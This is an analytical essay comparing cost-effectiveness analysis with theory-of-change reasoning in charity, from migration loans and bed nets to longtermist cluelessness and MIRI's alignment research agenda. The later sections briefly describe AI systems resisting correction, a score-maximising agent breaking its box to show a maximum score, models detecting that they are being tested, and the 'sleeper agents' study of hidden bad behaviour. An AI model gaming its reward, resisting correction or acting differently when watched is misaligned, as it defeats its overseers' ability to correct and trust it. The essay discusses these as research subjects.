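Monitoring was more useful than the trial for working out what had gone wrong, because the trial showed only that migration hadn't risen. The monitoring records showed that lending almost stopped once it reached 40,000 loans, and that only 62 percent of the households that accepted an offer received the money. Staff revisited just 20 percent of the households that had said they weren't interested, although 60 percent of those revisited accepted. Staff may have gone back to the families that seemed easiest to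 persuade, so more visits might not have worked as well. But the figures gave Evidence Action something specific to change, much as the tests of each link did for the Bangladesh nutrition project.

The close supervision in the pilots may also have helped them work. In 2008 the survey team itself found the households and made the offers. Mitchell and colleagues point out that studies often leave evaluation out of a programme's cost. If the programme works only with that supervision, a cost-effectiveness estimate should include the cost of supervision.

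### Repairs after a failure

Researchers had an explanation for every disappointing result from No Lean Season. They thought strikes and political violence might have spoiled the 2013 trial. They blamed the 2017 result mainly on poor targeting, though they also considered severe flooding. They blamed the 2018 result partly on overstretched loan officers. Any of these explanations could be right. But if supporters can add a new condition to a theory of change after each failure, no result will count against it.

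A funder who accepts such an explanation should also expect the programme to fail more often. The researchers estimated that disruption like that of 2013 happens about one year in ten. If 2017 was another bad year, two of the first four trials took place in bad years. At a rate of one bad year in ten, the chance of at least two in four is about 5 percent. Bad years are therefore probably more common than estimated, and the programme is worth less on average. GiveWell acknowledged that if flooding was to blame, it would have to expect such failures more often.

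The remedy is to write down, before testing the repaired theory, what it predicts and what result would end the project. The explanation about loan targets predicted that migration would rise towards the level in the pilots without the targets. Evidence Action stopped raising money for the programme and ran another trial, expecting the result to decide the programme's future. A threshold set in advance, such as a rise of 20 points, would have made the eventual 12 points a clear failure. Without one, supporters and critics can disagree about whether 12 points is a partial recovery or a second disappointment.

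### A better use of the money

Evidence Action closed No Lean Season without waiting for the result. In February 2019 it heard allegations that its local partner had tried to bribe the government agency that approved the programme, and it ended the partnership. *We’re Shutting Down No Lean Season, Our Seasonal Migration Program* reports that an independent investigation couldn't corroborate any bribe, although the partner's limited cooperation and conflicting staff accounts made it hard to establish what had happened. Finding a new partner and rebuilding the programme might have taken one to two years. Evidence Action chose to close it because, after the 2017 result, it thought it had better uses for the time and money, but it did not claim that the loans don't work.

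As with the nutrition project, the theory of change could not have settled that comparison. Even at half GiveWell's original estimate, the programme would be about two and a half times as cost-effective as cash transfers, which might justify continuing it if they were the only alternative. But GiveWell had other programmes to compare it with, and removed it from its list because of the lower estimate and the weaker evidence.

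A persuasive mechanism can discourage people from comparing a project with its alternatives. The PlayPump was a merry-go-round that pumped water as children played on it. Rethink Priorities' *Does Your Charity Actually Help?* says donors committed $60 million before anyone had rigorously tested it. Children had to play for hours to raise enough water, and the work often fell to women, who found it impractical and undignified. A trial would have revealed these problems, but donors also needed to compare the PlayPump with ordinary hand pumps, because even if it had worked, the same money might have provided more water that way.

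A donor can fix this by naming the best alternative use of the money and estimating, even roughly, what it would achieve. In his report, Carlsmith chose not to cover which interventions might reduce the risk or how they compare with work on other problems, so a donor would have to estimate that separately.

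## Does either method work when the outcome lies far in the future?

A donor who compares mosquito nets with work on extinction risk has to decide how much weight to give people who may live thousands of years from now. Griffes preferred theories of change for such choices because he thought no estimate of far-future effects was credible. If he is right, a cost-effectiveness analysis either omits most of an action's effects or relies on guesses about them.

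Another commenter in the 2018 thread asked whether a chain of reasoning about the far future is also a model that includes far-future effects. Griffes replied that such reasoning produces no figure, but this doesn't answer the objection. If nobody can predict how a policy will affect people in the year 3000, a theory of change that ends with those people being better off has the same defect as a spreadsheet that estimates the effect on them. Griffes could still be right that the spreadsheet is useless.

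### The price of a smaller risk

Suppose a grant of $10 million lowers the risk of human extinction by one in a million. If we count only the 8 billion people alive today, the grant saves 8,000 lives in expectation, at $1,250 each. That is about a third of GiveWell's cost per life saved for nets in Ituri. If the grant lowers the risk by only one in a billion, each life costs $1.25 million, and nets are more than 300 times as cost-effective. The grant and the nets are equally cost-effective if the grant lowers the risk by about one in three million.

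Nobody knows which of these figures is closest for any real grant. Researchers could estimate the effect of nets by comparing thousands of children with and without them. But human extinction can happen only once and would leave no one to record it, so a donor has no data to distinguish one in a million from one in a billion.

Far more is at stake if future people count. In his 2003 essay "Astronomical Waste", the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that each year's delay in settling space means a vast number of potential people never live, but that humanity's survival matters far more than how soon it settles space. If humanity could last a billion years, cutting the risk of losing that future by one percentage point would justify a delay of ten million years. He concluded that a utilitarian should concentrate on reducing existential risk.

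Later writers added population estimates. The preprint *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025) cites several of them and questions them. Bostrom's most conservative estimate in 2013 was at least 10 quadrillion future lives, assuming humanity lives on Earth for a billion years. Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill used 100 trillion as a restricted estimate, and their main estimate was ten billion times higher. The table shows what $10 million would buy under these estimates.

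| Lives at stake | Cost per life if the risk falls by one in a million | Cost per life if it falls by one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion (people alive now) | $1,250 | $1.25 million |
| 50 billion (20% extinction risk every century) | $200 | $200,000 |
| 100 trillion | $0.10 | $100 |
| 10 quadrillion | $0.001 | $1 |

The highest figure is more than a billion times the lowest. In the rough simulation of the Ituri grant, the middle half of the results varied by a factor of about five.

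The second row reflects an objection from Thorstad, who argues that such calculations leave out the risk of extinction in later centuries. If that risk is 20 percent in every century and humanity survives this one, it will complete five centuries on average, counting this one (1 ÷ 0.2). Removing all of this century's risk raises the chance of surviving it by 20 percentage points, so it is worth 0.2 × 5, or one century. If the risk is 1 percent per century, the gain is 0.01 × 100, which is also one century. At 10 billion lives per century, that is a huge benefit but not an astronomical one. To have even one chance in 100 million of lasting a billion years, humanity would have to keep its average risk below about one in 540,000 per century.

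Bostrom's defenders can reply that the risk may be high now and almost zero later, in which case surviving this century would secure an enormous future. They may be right, but their reply depends on a forecast of the risk over millions of centuries.

*Axiological Cluelessness* raises another doubt, about whether a long future would be good. It cites Philip Tetlock, who studied experts' political and economic forecasts for twenty years and found that their accuracy declined towards chance when they looked about five years ahead. Some demographers advise against forecasting population more than about 30 years ahead. The preprint argues that if we know nothing about life in a million years, we should consider a good future and an equally bad one equally likely. The expected value of the future is then zero, and preventing extinction is worth roughly the lives of the people who would have died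 in it, as in the first row of the table.

That conclusion is fragile because an analyst who puts numbers on the far future can reach almost any answer by changing inputs that nobody can check. If 10 quadrillion lives are at stake and the chance that they go well is 51 percent instead of 50, the expected value is equivalent to 200 trillion good lives. No evidence about the distant future could justify preferring 50 to 51.

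### GiveWell's model of faster AI development

Sometimes an analyst can't even tell whether an action helps or harms. GiveWell's *Differential technological development*, a 2015 post about Coefficient Giving's work, considered whether faster progress towards advanced AI would raise or lower the risk of extinction. Faster progress leaves less time to make AI safe, but if advanced AI arrives safely and removes other dangers, arriving earlier means fewer years of exposure to them.

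The model used a survey of participants at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks. The median participant put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 19 percent, of which 5 percentage points came from advanced AI. GiveWell spread the other 14 points evenly over the 85 years from 2015, so each year that AI arrived sooner would remove about 0.165 points of other risk. Speeding up AI by one year would therefore increase the total risk if it raised the risk from AI by more than that, from 5 percent to above roughly 5.165 percent.

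The model didn't include an estimate of how much the risk from AI would rise, because its author couldn't think of a simple and reasonable way to model it. Suppose twenty more years of safety research would halve the risk from AI. Each lost year would then add 0.125 points to that risk, and faster progress would make humanity slightly safer. But if fifteen years were enough, each lost year would add about 0.167 points, and faster progress would make humanity slightly less safe.

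The answer also depends on how large the risk from AI is compared with everything else. The second column below is GiveWell's. The third assumes, as in the twenty-year example, that each lost year raises the risk from AI by 2.5 percent of its original level.

| Risk from AI ÷ all other risks | Rise in AI risk that would cancel the benefit of one year | Effect of faster progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11.76% | Safer |
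| 0.3 | 3.92% | Safer |
| 1 | 1.18% | More dangerous |
| 3 | 0.39% | More dangerous |
| 10 | 0.12% | More dangerous |

The conference's ratio was about 0.36, and the effect reverses at about 0.47. One reader, Brian Tomasik, estimated the ratio at close to 10, and with that estimate the model's result counted against speeding up AI.

GiveWell had little confidence in the survey and listed many other weaknesses. Risks from sources other than AI won't be spread evenly over the century. If a dangerous technology would arrive in 2060 and advanced AI in 2050, bringing AI forward to 2045 wouldn't shorten anyone's exposure to that technology. AI might also fail to remove some dangers, such as nuclear weapons. The model also left out which country or company would develop advanced AI first.

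The model was still useful. Someone who reasons in words might write that faster progress leaves less time for safety research, that less research means more dangerous systems, and that faster progress is therefore bad. Each link is plausible, but the chain omits the years of exposure to other risks. Putting both routes in one formula exposed the omission and showed that a researcher would need to learn how much safer each extra year of preparation makes AI. But the sign of the result is not reliable enough for a funder to treat it as an answer.

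### Why nets have the same problem

Greaves thinks the problem of distant outcomes also applies to donations to AMF, not just to work on extinction. In her 2020 talk she argued that the effects missing from an analysis of nets are probably larger in total than the ones it includes, even in expected value. They are also much harder to estimate, because nobody can wait a century for the result of a trial. Distant effects matter just as much as near ones. For example, it would be wrong to press a button that set off a nuclear explosion in two thousand years' time.

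Her main example is population. A net may give a child sixty more years of life, and that child may grow up to have children. But parents tend to have fewer children when fewer of them die, so the population may end up smaller. The expected effect on later generations, of which there may be thousands, is unlikely to be exactly zero. Greaves doesn't know whether nets raise or lower future population, or whether a larger population would make prosperity, peace or survival more likely. She applauds GiveWell for adding many effects to its model over the years, but these additions don't resolve either uncertainty.

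Not every unpredictable effect is a problem. Friederich (2025), in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, sets out a distinction that Greaves drew in 2016:

- **Simple cluelessness.** Helping an old woman across the road delays other people by a few seconds, which may change which children they conceive. One of those children might become a tyrant, but walking past her is just as likely to have that result. The possibilities cancel out in expected value, so one should help her.
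- **Complex cluelessness.** There are real reasons to think the unforeseen effects of one option are better, real reasons to think they are worse, and no clear way to weigh them. Population growth is an example.

Under complex cluelessness, the considerations for and against an option aren't evenly balanced. If they were, a small extra benefit would settle the choice. But a donor who can't tell whether funding bed nets does more good than harm still couldn't tell if each net came with a free bar of soap.

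*Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with invented numbers. A gift to AMF does 10 units of good for a child at risk of malaria, and a gift to the Make-A-Wish Foundation does 1 unit for a sick child by granting a wish. Future generations gain 50 units if the world's resources last and lose 100 if they run out. The chance that resources run out is 30 percent if the donor chooses Make-A-Wish. If the donor chooses AMF, population growth might raise that chance, and the donor can say only that it is between 30 and 80 percent.

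The gift to Make-A-Wish is worth 1 − (0.3 × 100) + (0.7 × 50), or 6 units. The gift to AMF is worth between −60 and 15 units, depending on the chance of running out, and is the better choice only if that chance is below 36 percent. No real donation could have so large an effect, but in real cases too, a large effect whose direction nobody knows can far outweigh a small, certain benefit.

Friederich thinks the worry about nets can be answered. Decades of evidence count against the general fear that saving lives leads to ecological collapse, since life expectancy has risen and the predicted disasters haven't happened. Researchers can investigate local side effects one by one, as GiveWell has done for insecticide resistance and for skilled workers drawn away from other jobs. A freak result, such as a net saving a future warlord, is a case of simple cluelessness and can be ignored. The answers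 about local side effects and freak results are convincing. The answer about collapse addresses fears for our own time but not Greaves's full concern, which covers thousands of generations and includes wars and technologies that don't exist yet.

MIRI (2014) published an email conversation that contains a more optimistic argument, evidently Karnofsky's. He gives future people the same weight as present ones, and suggests that donating to Africa may still be the best way to help them. To the extent that humanity's prospects look bright, he credits past people who took well-understood opportunities to do good more than those who bet on uncertain probabilities. This gives donors a reason to expect bed nets to help in the long run. But nobody has measured how much of today's prosperity came from each group, and the same progress produced nuclear weapons.

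### Steering without a map

Griffes's response to cluelessness was to improve humanity's ability to deal with whatever comes. *Quick takeaways from Griffes' Doing good while clueless* (Buhler, 2025) summarises his analogy of travellers in a spacecraft who are looking for a star system to settle and have an incomplete map. They need a clear idea of what they want, the ability to agree on a destination, the wisdom to recognise a good one, a powerful enough ship and some ability to see ahead. Griffes called these five attributes "steering capacity". To build it on Earth, he favoured working out what matters morally, improving governance and forecasting, reducing existential risk and building up resources.

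This is more useful than just admitting ignorance, because a funder can look for ways to improve forecasting and check whether they work. Buhler objects that Griffes assumes an incomplete map when there may be no map beyond a certain point. Well-intentioned travellers might do more harm than careless ones for reasons nobody has thought of. When Griffes asked what he would prefer, Buhler said he knew of no attribute that escaped the problem, since even improving forecasting might turn out to be harmful.

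Buhler is right that the ship analogy doesn't prove the five attributes are good. But anything might turn out to be harmful, so his objection is strongest where someone can explain how the harm would happen. That is easy to do for power, since more powerful technology also makes larger disasters possible. It is harder to explain how better forecasting would usually make things worse, though a hostile government could use it too.

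### Aiming at the long term

Greaves favours choosing actions for their long-run effects from the start, particularly actions that reduce the risk of extinction or permanent dystopia. She and MacAskill call this view strong longtermism. It is appealing because, if the far future dominates the calculation anyway, a donor should look for actions whose intended effect on it is large enough to outweigh the unintended ones.

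Friederich accepts that our time may offer unusual opportunities of this kind. Present risks may be exceptionally high, or advanced AI may soon fix humanity's values for millions of years. He objects that attempts to use these opportunities are especially likely to backfire, and gives the example of research on solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. The theory of change has six steps:

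1. Researchers learn whether the method is feasible.
2. They inform policymakers.
3. Governments make plans to use it.
4. Aircraft or other equipment put tiny particles into the upper atmosphere.
5. The particles reflect some sunlight.
6. The planet is cooler than it would otherwise have been.

The main danger begins at the second link, where policymakers who believe they have a cheap remedy may do less to cut emissions. Someone could check every link and still miss this. Suppose the research has a 5 percent chance of leading to one degree of cooling, and a 50 percent chance of weakening climate policy enough to add a tenth of a degree. The expected benefit and harm are then equal, so a small change in either probability decides whether the project should go ahead. The particles would also change rainfall. A small trial wouldn't settle the matter, because the trial itself might weaken governments'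 resolve to cut emissions.

Friederich gives other examples. Reducing nuclear stockpiles could make a first strike more tempting. Research on dangerous pathogens could cause the outbreak it was meant to prevent. A company that joins the race to build advanced AI to make it safer could bring it about before anyone knows how to make it safe. In each case the harmful route is as easy to understand as the helpful one, so a donor can't dismiss it as simple cluelessness.

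These examples are a good reason to doubt particular projects, but they don't show that every project is equally doubtful. Kollin and colleagues quote Greaves and MacAskill's view that no reasonable set of probabilities would include one on which work to reduce AI risk saves only 0.001 lives per $100 ($100,000 per life), a modest standard if trillions of lives are at stake. Kollin and colleagues call this confidence unjustified. They add that we are unaware of many ways our actions could affect the future, and nobody can sensibly assign a probability to possibilities they haven't thought of. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, has since made this "unawareness argument" the centre of the debate and invited people to refute it.

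### Setting aside what nobody can judge

Many people feel that a donor should choose AMF over Make-A-Wish even if the effect on distant generations is unknown. Kollin and colleagues try to turn this intuition into a rule, which they call bracketing. The donor ignores the people for whom it is unclear which option is better and decides by the effects on everyone else. In the example with invented numbers, the donor sets aside future generations and compares 10 units with 1.

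They consider two versions. In the bottom-up version, the donor looks at each person separately and ignores anyone for whom it is unclear which option is better. This can go wrong when the better option is unclear for each of two people but clear for the two combined. Suppose option A gives Ann 1 unit of benefit and gives 10 to either Bob or Carl, depending on an event whose probability nobody knows. Option B gives Ann nothing and gives 20 to whichever of the two men would get nothing under A. Nobody can say which option is better for Bob or for Carl, so the donor ignores them both and picks A for Ann's sake. But B produces 20 units in total whatever happens, while A produces 11.

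Kollin and colleagues therefore prefer the top-down version, in which the donor looks for the largest groups whose total clearly favors one option. Here that group is all three people, so the donor chooses B. If several such groups favor different options, the rule doesn't determine which to choose.

The main objection to both versions is that they can rank one option above a second, the second above a third, and the third above the first. In the next table, the probability of the event is again unknown.

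| Option | Dee | Ed, if the event happens | Ed, if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Y | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| Z | 0 | 10 | 20 |

Whether X or Y is better for Ed depends on the event, so the donor ignores him and chooses X for Dee's sake. The donor chooses Y over Z for the same reason. But Z is better for Ed than X however the event turns out, and he gains more than Dee loses, so the donor chooses Z over X. Someone who plans ahead using this circular ranking may accept a slightly worse version of X when they could have kept X without giving anything up.

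Kollin and colleagues reply that the donor should first reject any plan that is clearly worse overall than another available plan, then apply bracketing to the rest. This prevents the loss, but they aren't confident that it is the best fix, partly because it may not recommend gathering information even when that seems plainly worthwhile, which is a serious gap for a funder of research.

If bracketing gives an answer at all, it favours nets and other near-term work over attempts to shape the distant future. DiGiovanni, one of its inventors, doubts that it will give one. In *Results* (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026), a report on an essay competition about cluelessness, he points out that a gift to AMF seems good for some far-future people and bad for others. The donor therefore can't set all of these people aside on the grounds that the effects on them are unclear, and those effects support conflicting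 conclusions about the gift.

The competition attracted 76 essays in August 2026. The winner, Elliott Thornley, argued that a clueless person can still rule out some options. Suppose one project does 10 units of good if an event happens and nothing otherwise, a second does 10 units only if the event doesn't happen, and a third does 4 units either way. The third is never the best choice, and choosing between the first two by coin toss gives an expected 5 units whatever the event's probability. Jesse Clifton, another author of the bracketing paper, liked the argument but was reluctant to act on it, because an option that is best on one set of probabilities may be terrible on another.

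One of the runners-up, Magnus Vinding, proposed comparing the midpoints of the ranges instead of requiring one option to be better under every probability in the range. In the donation example, the midpoint for AMF is −22.5, so his method favours Make-A-Wish. If the highest believable chance of running out of resources is 40 percent instead of 80, the midpoint becomes 7.5 and AMF comes out ahead. Clifton worries that nobody can say where such a range ends.

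According to Aldred and Tremlett, the judges did not significantly change their minds, and they withheld a special prize of up to $50,000. This is weak evidence that the argument for cluelessness is sound, because DiGiovanni both judged the entries and wrote the argument they had to attack.

### Choosing where to stop

None of these responses makes the distant future predictable. In practice, a funder picks an intermediate goal, such as fewer child deaths, better forecasting or a lower risk of nuclear war, and assumes that reaching it will be good in the long run.

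A theory of change can work well up to the point where the goal is reached. If the goal is to dismantle 1,000 nuclear warheads, a funder can check whether governments sign a treaty, whether their parliaments ratify it and whether inspectors count fewer warheads afterwards. But these checks don't show whether having fewer warheads makes war less likely or a first strike more tempting. Under Griffes's proposal, a funder therefore still faces the problem of far-future effects when choosing the goal.

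Cost-effectiveness analysis can stop at the same place. An analyst could estimate the cost per warhead dismantled without saying anything about the year 3000, just as GiveWell estimates the cost per life saved. A distant outcome is therefore no reason to prefer one method to the other.

Anyone who uses either method should defend the last link, from the intermediate goal to a better future, separately from the others. At a minimum, they should write down the most plausible way success could do harm, as Friederich did for geoengineering, and look for evidence on it before spending much money. MIRI's last link was that aligned AI would preserve a future with an astronomical number of lives, but a researcher can't use that number to choose which mathematical problem to solve first.

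## How did MIRI choose its research problems?

MIRI's researchers knew they wanted an aligned AI system before they knew which mathematical problems to work on. They found the problems by backward mapping, and their published reasons include no cost per outcome, which supports Griffes's guess about their method. In *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) described six research topics and explained why they had chosen them. Soares described the method again in 2015 in "MIRI's Approach", a MIRI fundraising post.

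Soares first narrowed the task by having MIRI assume that the first smarter-than-human AI would be new software, not a copy of a human brain, and do almost only technical research. He accepted that a safe design is useless if nobody builds it, but he left that problem to others.

### The question and the filters

MIRI's researchers looked for problems they still couldn't solve "even if the challenge were far simpler". For instance, they might imagine an AI system with a very simple goal and as much computing power as it could use. If they still couldn't say how to program it, they were probably missing a basic concept, which faster hardware wouldn't provide.

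The question produced far more problems than MIRI's three researchers could handle, so they applied three filters.

| Filter | What a problem has to satisfy | What the filter excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Tractable | Someone can do useful mathematics on it today | Aligning a real smarter-than-human system, since nobody had a design for one |
| Uncrowded | Ordinary AI research is unlikely to solve it | Program verification (proving that software meets its specification), which many people already studied |
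| Critical | People must solve it before they can safely leave it to a machine | Computer vision and language processing, which a capable AI system could improve by itself |

The critical filter reflects MIRI's expectation that AI systems would eventually do much of the research. If a system's design leads it to resist correction, its makers can't rely on it to work out how to build systems that accept correction, so people have to solve that problem first.

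The 2014 agenda also required topics to help make AI systems aligned and not just more capable. The chosen topics only partly met this requirement. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledged that a better theory of reasoning could also help people build powerful AI, but they thought it would help alignment much more, though they didn't estimate either effect. If they were wrong, the research could bring the danger closer, as in Friederich's examples of projects that backfire.

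### From a diamond to a mathematical problem

Soares's main example was a program whose goal is to fill the universe with as much diamond as possible. It runs on a computer the size of Jupiter, with an internet connection and some robotic factories. Nobody knows how to write this program, even though diamond is easy to define as carbon atoms that each bond to four other carbon atoms.

If the goal were a high score from a box that asks questions and marks the answers, programmers would know what to do, at least in principle:

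1. Treat every possible program up to some length as a hypothesis about how the box works.
2. Discard the hypotheses that conflict with what the box has done so far.
3. Give more weight to simpler hypotheses. In the usual scheme each extra bit of length halves the weight, so a 12-bit hypothesis counts a quarter as much as a 10-bit one.
4. Use the remaining hypotheses to predict the score from every possible series of actions, and choose the best.

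No real computer could finish these steps, but they are a complete solution if the box is indestructible. If it isn't, the highest-scoring plan is probably to break it open and make it show the maximum score.

The diamond program has no box to give it a score, so it has to model the world, predict the result of each plan, and measure how much diamond each predicted result contains. The hypotheses in the box example don't help with this, because each is an opaque program that outputs only what the sensors would detect. If the diamond program instead counted the diamonds its cameras would show, a photograph of diamonds would score the same as real ones.

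Programmers could instead give the program a model of the world made of atoms and label the carbon atoms. Counting would be easy until the program learned more physics and switched to a model made of protons, neutrons and electrons. Nothing in the new model would be labeled "carbon", so the count would drop to zero even though every diamond was still there. They could add a rule that a nucleus with six protons is carbon, but the program might then switch to a model based on quantum fields, or on physics that no human knows.

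Soares and Fallenstein called this problem ontology identification. The program's goal and its model of the world use different concepts, so the program needs a reliable way to find the things in the goal within the model. A mathematician could study this in 2014 without any advanced AI system. Most AI researchers could ignore it, because they gave their systems a reward signal instead of a goal in the outside world. It also seems critical, since a system that has misidentified its goal can't be relied on to correct the mistake. Solving the problem for diamond would be only a start, because nobody can define human wellbeing in terms of atoms.

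### The chess analogy

Soares used the history of computer chess to argue that a solution can be useful even if it needs a computer the size of Jupiter. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, must have a person hidden inside. It did, but one of his arguments was that no machine could play chess, because chess moves don't follow necessarily from one another as the steps of a calculation do.

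In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described how a computer could play chess perfectly. It would list every move, every reply and so on to the end of the game, then work backwards from the final positions to the best move now. Nobody can run this procedure, because with about 30 legal moves in each position, looking ten moves ahead for both players means more than 10²⁹ sequences. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion 46 years after Shannon's paper, searched only part of the tree and used rules of thumb for the rest. Soares and Fallenstein thought it would be very hard to design trustworthy rules of thumb without knowing what the rules are meant to approximate.

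The chess analogy shows that an impractical theory can help engineers, but it is weaker evidence that MIRI's theory would. Deep Blue searched a smaller version of Shannon's tree, so the theory applied directly. The engineers who built today's neural networks did not start from an ideal diamond-maximiser and look for practical approximations.

Soares also cited the theory of computation, which Alan Turing and Alonzo Church developed before there were modern computers, and Andrey Kolmogorov's foundations for probability. All his examples are successes, and a fair track record would also include theories that people developed in advance and never used.

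His most relevant example was DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Its founders treated a theoretical account of ideal learning as one of four signs that it was time to start building general AI. One of them, Shane Legg, had written that account as his thesis. This suggests that people who build real systems value such theory. But in that case the theory encouraged them to build powerful AI, which isn't the same as helping them make it safe.

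### Filters instead of a ranking

The procedure differs from cost-effectiveness analysis in four ways.

| | Cost-effectiveness analysis | MIRI's procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of outcome | One that all the options share, such as deaths averted | None, because every problem serves the same goal |
| Denominator | Money or effort | None, though the size of the team limits how many problems it can take on |
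| Probability | Analysts multiply by it | Researchers judge whether a problem passes each filter |
| What can change the choice | A new value for any input | A problem becomes crowded, proves intractable or turns out to be safe to delegate |

The filters resemble the scale, tractability and neglectedness criteria that effective altruists use to compare causes. "Uncrowded" is another word for neglected. "Critical" takes the place of scale, but it concerns whether people must solve a problem first and is a poor measure of how much good a solution would do.

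Pass-or-fail filters also discard information about how much problems differ. Suppose a year's work has a 30 percent chance of solving one problem and a 5 percent chance of solving another, but solving the second would reduce the risk ten times as much. Both might pass every filter, which would give no reason to prefer either, even though the second has the higher expected value (0.05 × 10 = 0.5, against 0.3 × 1 = 0.3). MIRI settled such choices by judgement. In 2016, for example, Soares gave one topic a lower priority partly because he was less sure that any easy progress remained.

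In its planning, MIRI treated money mainly as a limit on growth. It set the targets for its 2017 fundraiser by estimating how fast it could grow while keeping enough money to run for a year and a half. It needed $850,000 to carry out its full two-year growth plan, and with $1.25 million it could add staff about twice as fast if hiring went well. Donors could see how much their money would help the team grow, but not how much it would reduce the risk.

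Soares and Fallenstein considered that their work might prove irrelevant, but replied that the choice was between starting now and trying to produce all the theory at the last minute. This choice leaves out the other alignment research the same people could have done, which anyone ranking the options would have had to include.

### Would the theory fit real systems?

The weakest assumption in MIRI's theory of change was that its solutions would apply to the systems that companies build. Soares claimed that the solutions would help make future AI systems safer "regardless of their architecture", but acknowledged that this was controversial.

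Companies now build their most capable systems with deep learning. They train large neural networks by gradient descent, which adjusts a network's internal numbers in small steps to reduce its errors. No programmer writes the network's model of the world, so nobody can just label the carbon in it. The difficulty that Soares described may still be real, since it is hard to find out whether a network represents diamond and, if so, where among those numbers. But a solution to the idealised problem might not help researchers find this out.

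Critics say MIRI never properly accounted for this change. Yudkowsky's early writing was about hand-coded systems, and for years he expected little from neural networks, which he has since admitted was a mistake. In *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter called Yarrow quotes the critic Clara Collier, who objects that the technology has changed completely while MIRI's conclusions have stayed the same. Collier adds that training on human writing may give AI systems some human values. Yarrow thinks that if deep learning makes no difference to MIRI's conclusions, MIRI should explain why.

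Duncan Sabien, who works for MIRI, replied that Yudkowsky's argument never depended on a particular technology. If engineers would struggle to align a system they had written by hand and fully understood, they will find it even harder to align one they grew by training. Sabien believes that recent cases of deception and hacking by AI systems confirm what MIRI has predicted for years.

His reply is a reasonable defence of MIRI's warning but a poor one of its research plan. Every kind of AI system could pose the same danger but need a different remedy. Sabien himself makes an exception for the possibility that only a particular architecture can be reliably aligned. If so, there may be no theory that works for every architecture.

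### Starting from what works

Other alignment researchers avoid this weak link by starting with the systems they already have. In forward chaining, a researcher quickly extends something that works and finds out along the way what it might be good for. In a 2024 interview, *How I select alignment research projects*, Ethan Perez of Anthropic describes using both forward chaining and backward mapping.

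One of Perez's small projects was about whether an AI model can tell that people are testing it. If it can, its behaviour in tests may be a poor guide to its behaviour in use. Perez knew other researchers cared about this, but he hadn't ranked it against other topics. He thought of a question, tried it on some models and got an interesting result. When this happens, he writes up about a day's experiments, explains why they might matter, and asks colleagues whether to continue.

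The advantage is that mistakes take little time. If one idea in twenty is good and each takes a day to try, a researcher can expect to find a good one in about a month. Perez also uses a version of the uncrowded filter. If another team is planning something similar, he suggests talking to them for half an hour, and he finds that their problem is almost always somewhat different. If it is the same and they have made progress, he would join them or work on something else.

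Perez thinks the approach works best when a new generation of models has just appeared and few people have explored it. He doesn't recommend that junior researchers without a mentor rely on it. It also suits some questions better than others. His colleague Evan Hubinger spent a week just thinking about what sort of behaviour to demonstrate before their team's "sleeper agents" study, which found that standard safety training sometimes fails to remove hidden bad behaviour from a model. When a problem has a deadline, Perez starts from the goal. He was working on models' resistance to users who try to get round their safeguards because he expected failures to become dangerous soon.

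Results from forward chaining apply at least to the systems that researchers tested, but a method that works on today's models may fail on one that is smarter than its makers. MIRI's leaders have said that most alignment research either doesn't address the central problem or assumes away its hardest part. If they are right, doing more of it faster will achieve little. But if good research plans already exist and nobody has time to carry them out, a quick experimenter is more useful than another theorist.

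### From new theory to new foundations

Soares did check MIRI's progress. In 2016 MIRI published his comparison of the previous year's results with what he had expected.

| Topic | Expected progress in 2015 | Actual progress |
|---|---|---|
| Naturalised induction: learning about a world that the learner is part of | Modest | Sizeable |
| Logical uncertainty: judging mathematical claims before there is time to prove them | Modest | Sizeable |
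| Decision theory: defining the best available action | Modest | Modest |
| Vingean reflection: when to trust a reasoner smarter than oneself | Modest | Modest |
| Error tolerance: designs that let people correct mistakes | Modest | Limited |
| Value specification: giving a system the right goals | Limited | Limited |

On this evidence, the research was going slightly better than planned. But Soares was grading his own team, and he graded only progress on the theory, so even six grades of "sizeable" would not have shown that the results applied to neural networks.

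MIRI responded to that doubt in the same update. It planned to devote about half of its research to a new programme, led by Jessica Taylor, which assumed that advanced AI would be broadly similar to the machine learning of the time.

In 2017 MIRI began another programme, with more engineering, which became its main focus until 2020. According to MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares was most excited by the programme's attempt to find practical new foundations for AI that people could align, without relying on gradient descent. MIRI would now try to change the systems to suit the theory. This made adoption harder, because even if MIRI succeeded, companies would have to replace a method that already worked well for them.

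MIRI's *2018 Update* introduced a policy of keeping research private by default. A MIRI employee, apparently Sabien again, later said that MIRI did this because it feared speeding up progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The 2014 agenda had mentioned this side effect but not estimated it. Secrecy may have reduced the danger, but it stopped outsiders from checking the new plan's links. Soares had also said he would publish his predictions from 2017 onwards, but predictions about secret research are of little use to outsiders.

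By December 2019 MIRI felt it was making steady progress but was disappointed with the concrete results. The *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) announced that MIRI was scaling the programme back. Soares judged that the programme had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to make it their main work, and MIRI repeated this verdict on the forum LessWrong.

In the 2025 discussion, the same employee said that the programme had been the right bet, although it produced essentially nothing. That could be true, because a 5 percent chance of solving alignment would be worth several years of a small team's work, even though such a bet would fail 19 times out of 20. But without seeing the work, an outsider can't tell a 5 percent chance from one in 10,000.

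He also considered the older theoretical work a great success because many of its ideas have become basic to discussions of agency. This is evidence that other researchers found the theory useful, but only weak evidence that it served the agenda's purpose, which was to help people build aligned systems.

### From alignment research to a halt

By 2023 MIRI's leaders also doubted that anyone would solve the problem in time. That autumn most of its researchers answered a poll on when they expected artificial general intelligence, and the median answer was nine years. In chess, 46 years passed between Shannon's theory and Deep Blue. A theory that takes decades to become practical is of little use if the systems arrive in nine years, although the 2014 agenda had presented its theory as worthwhile whether advanced AI was ten years away or a hundred.

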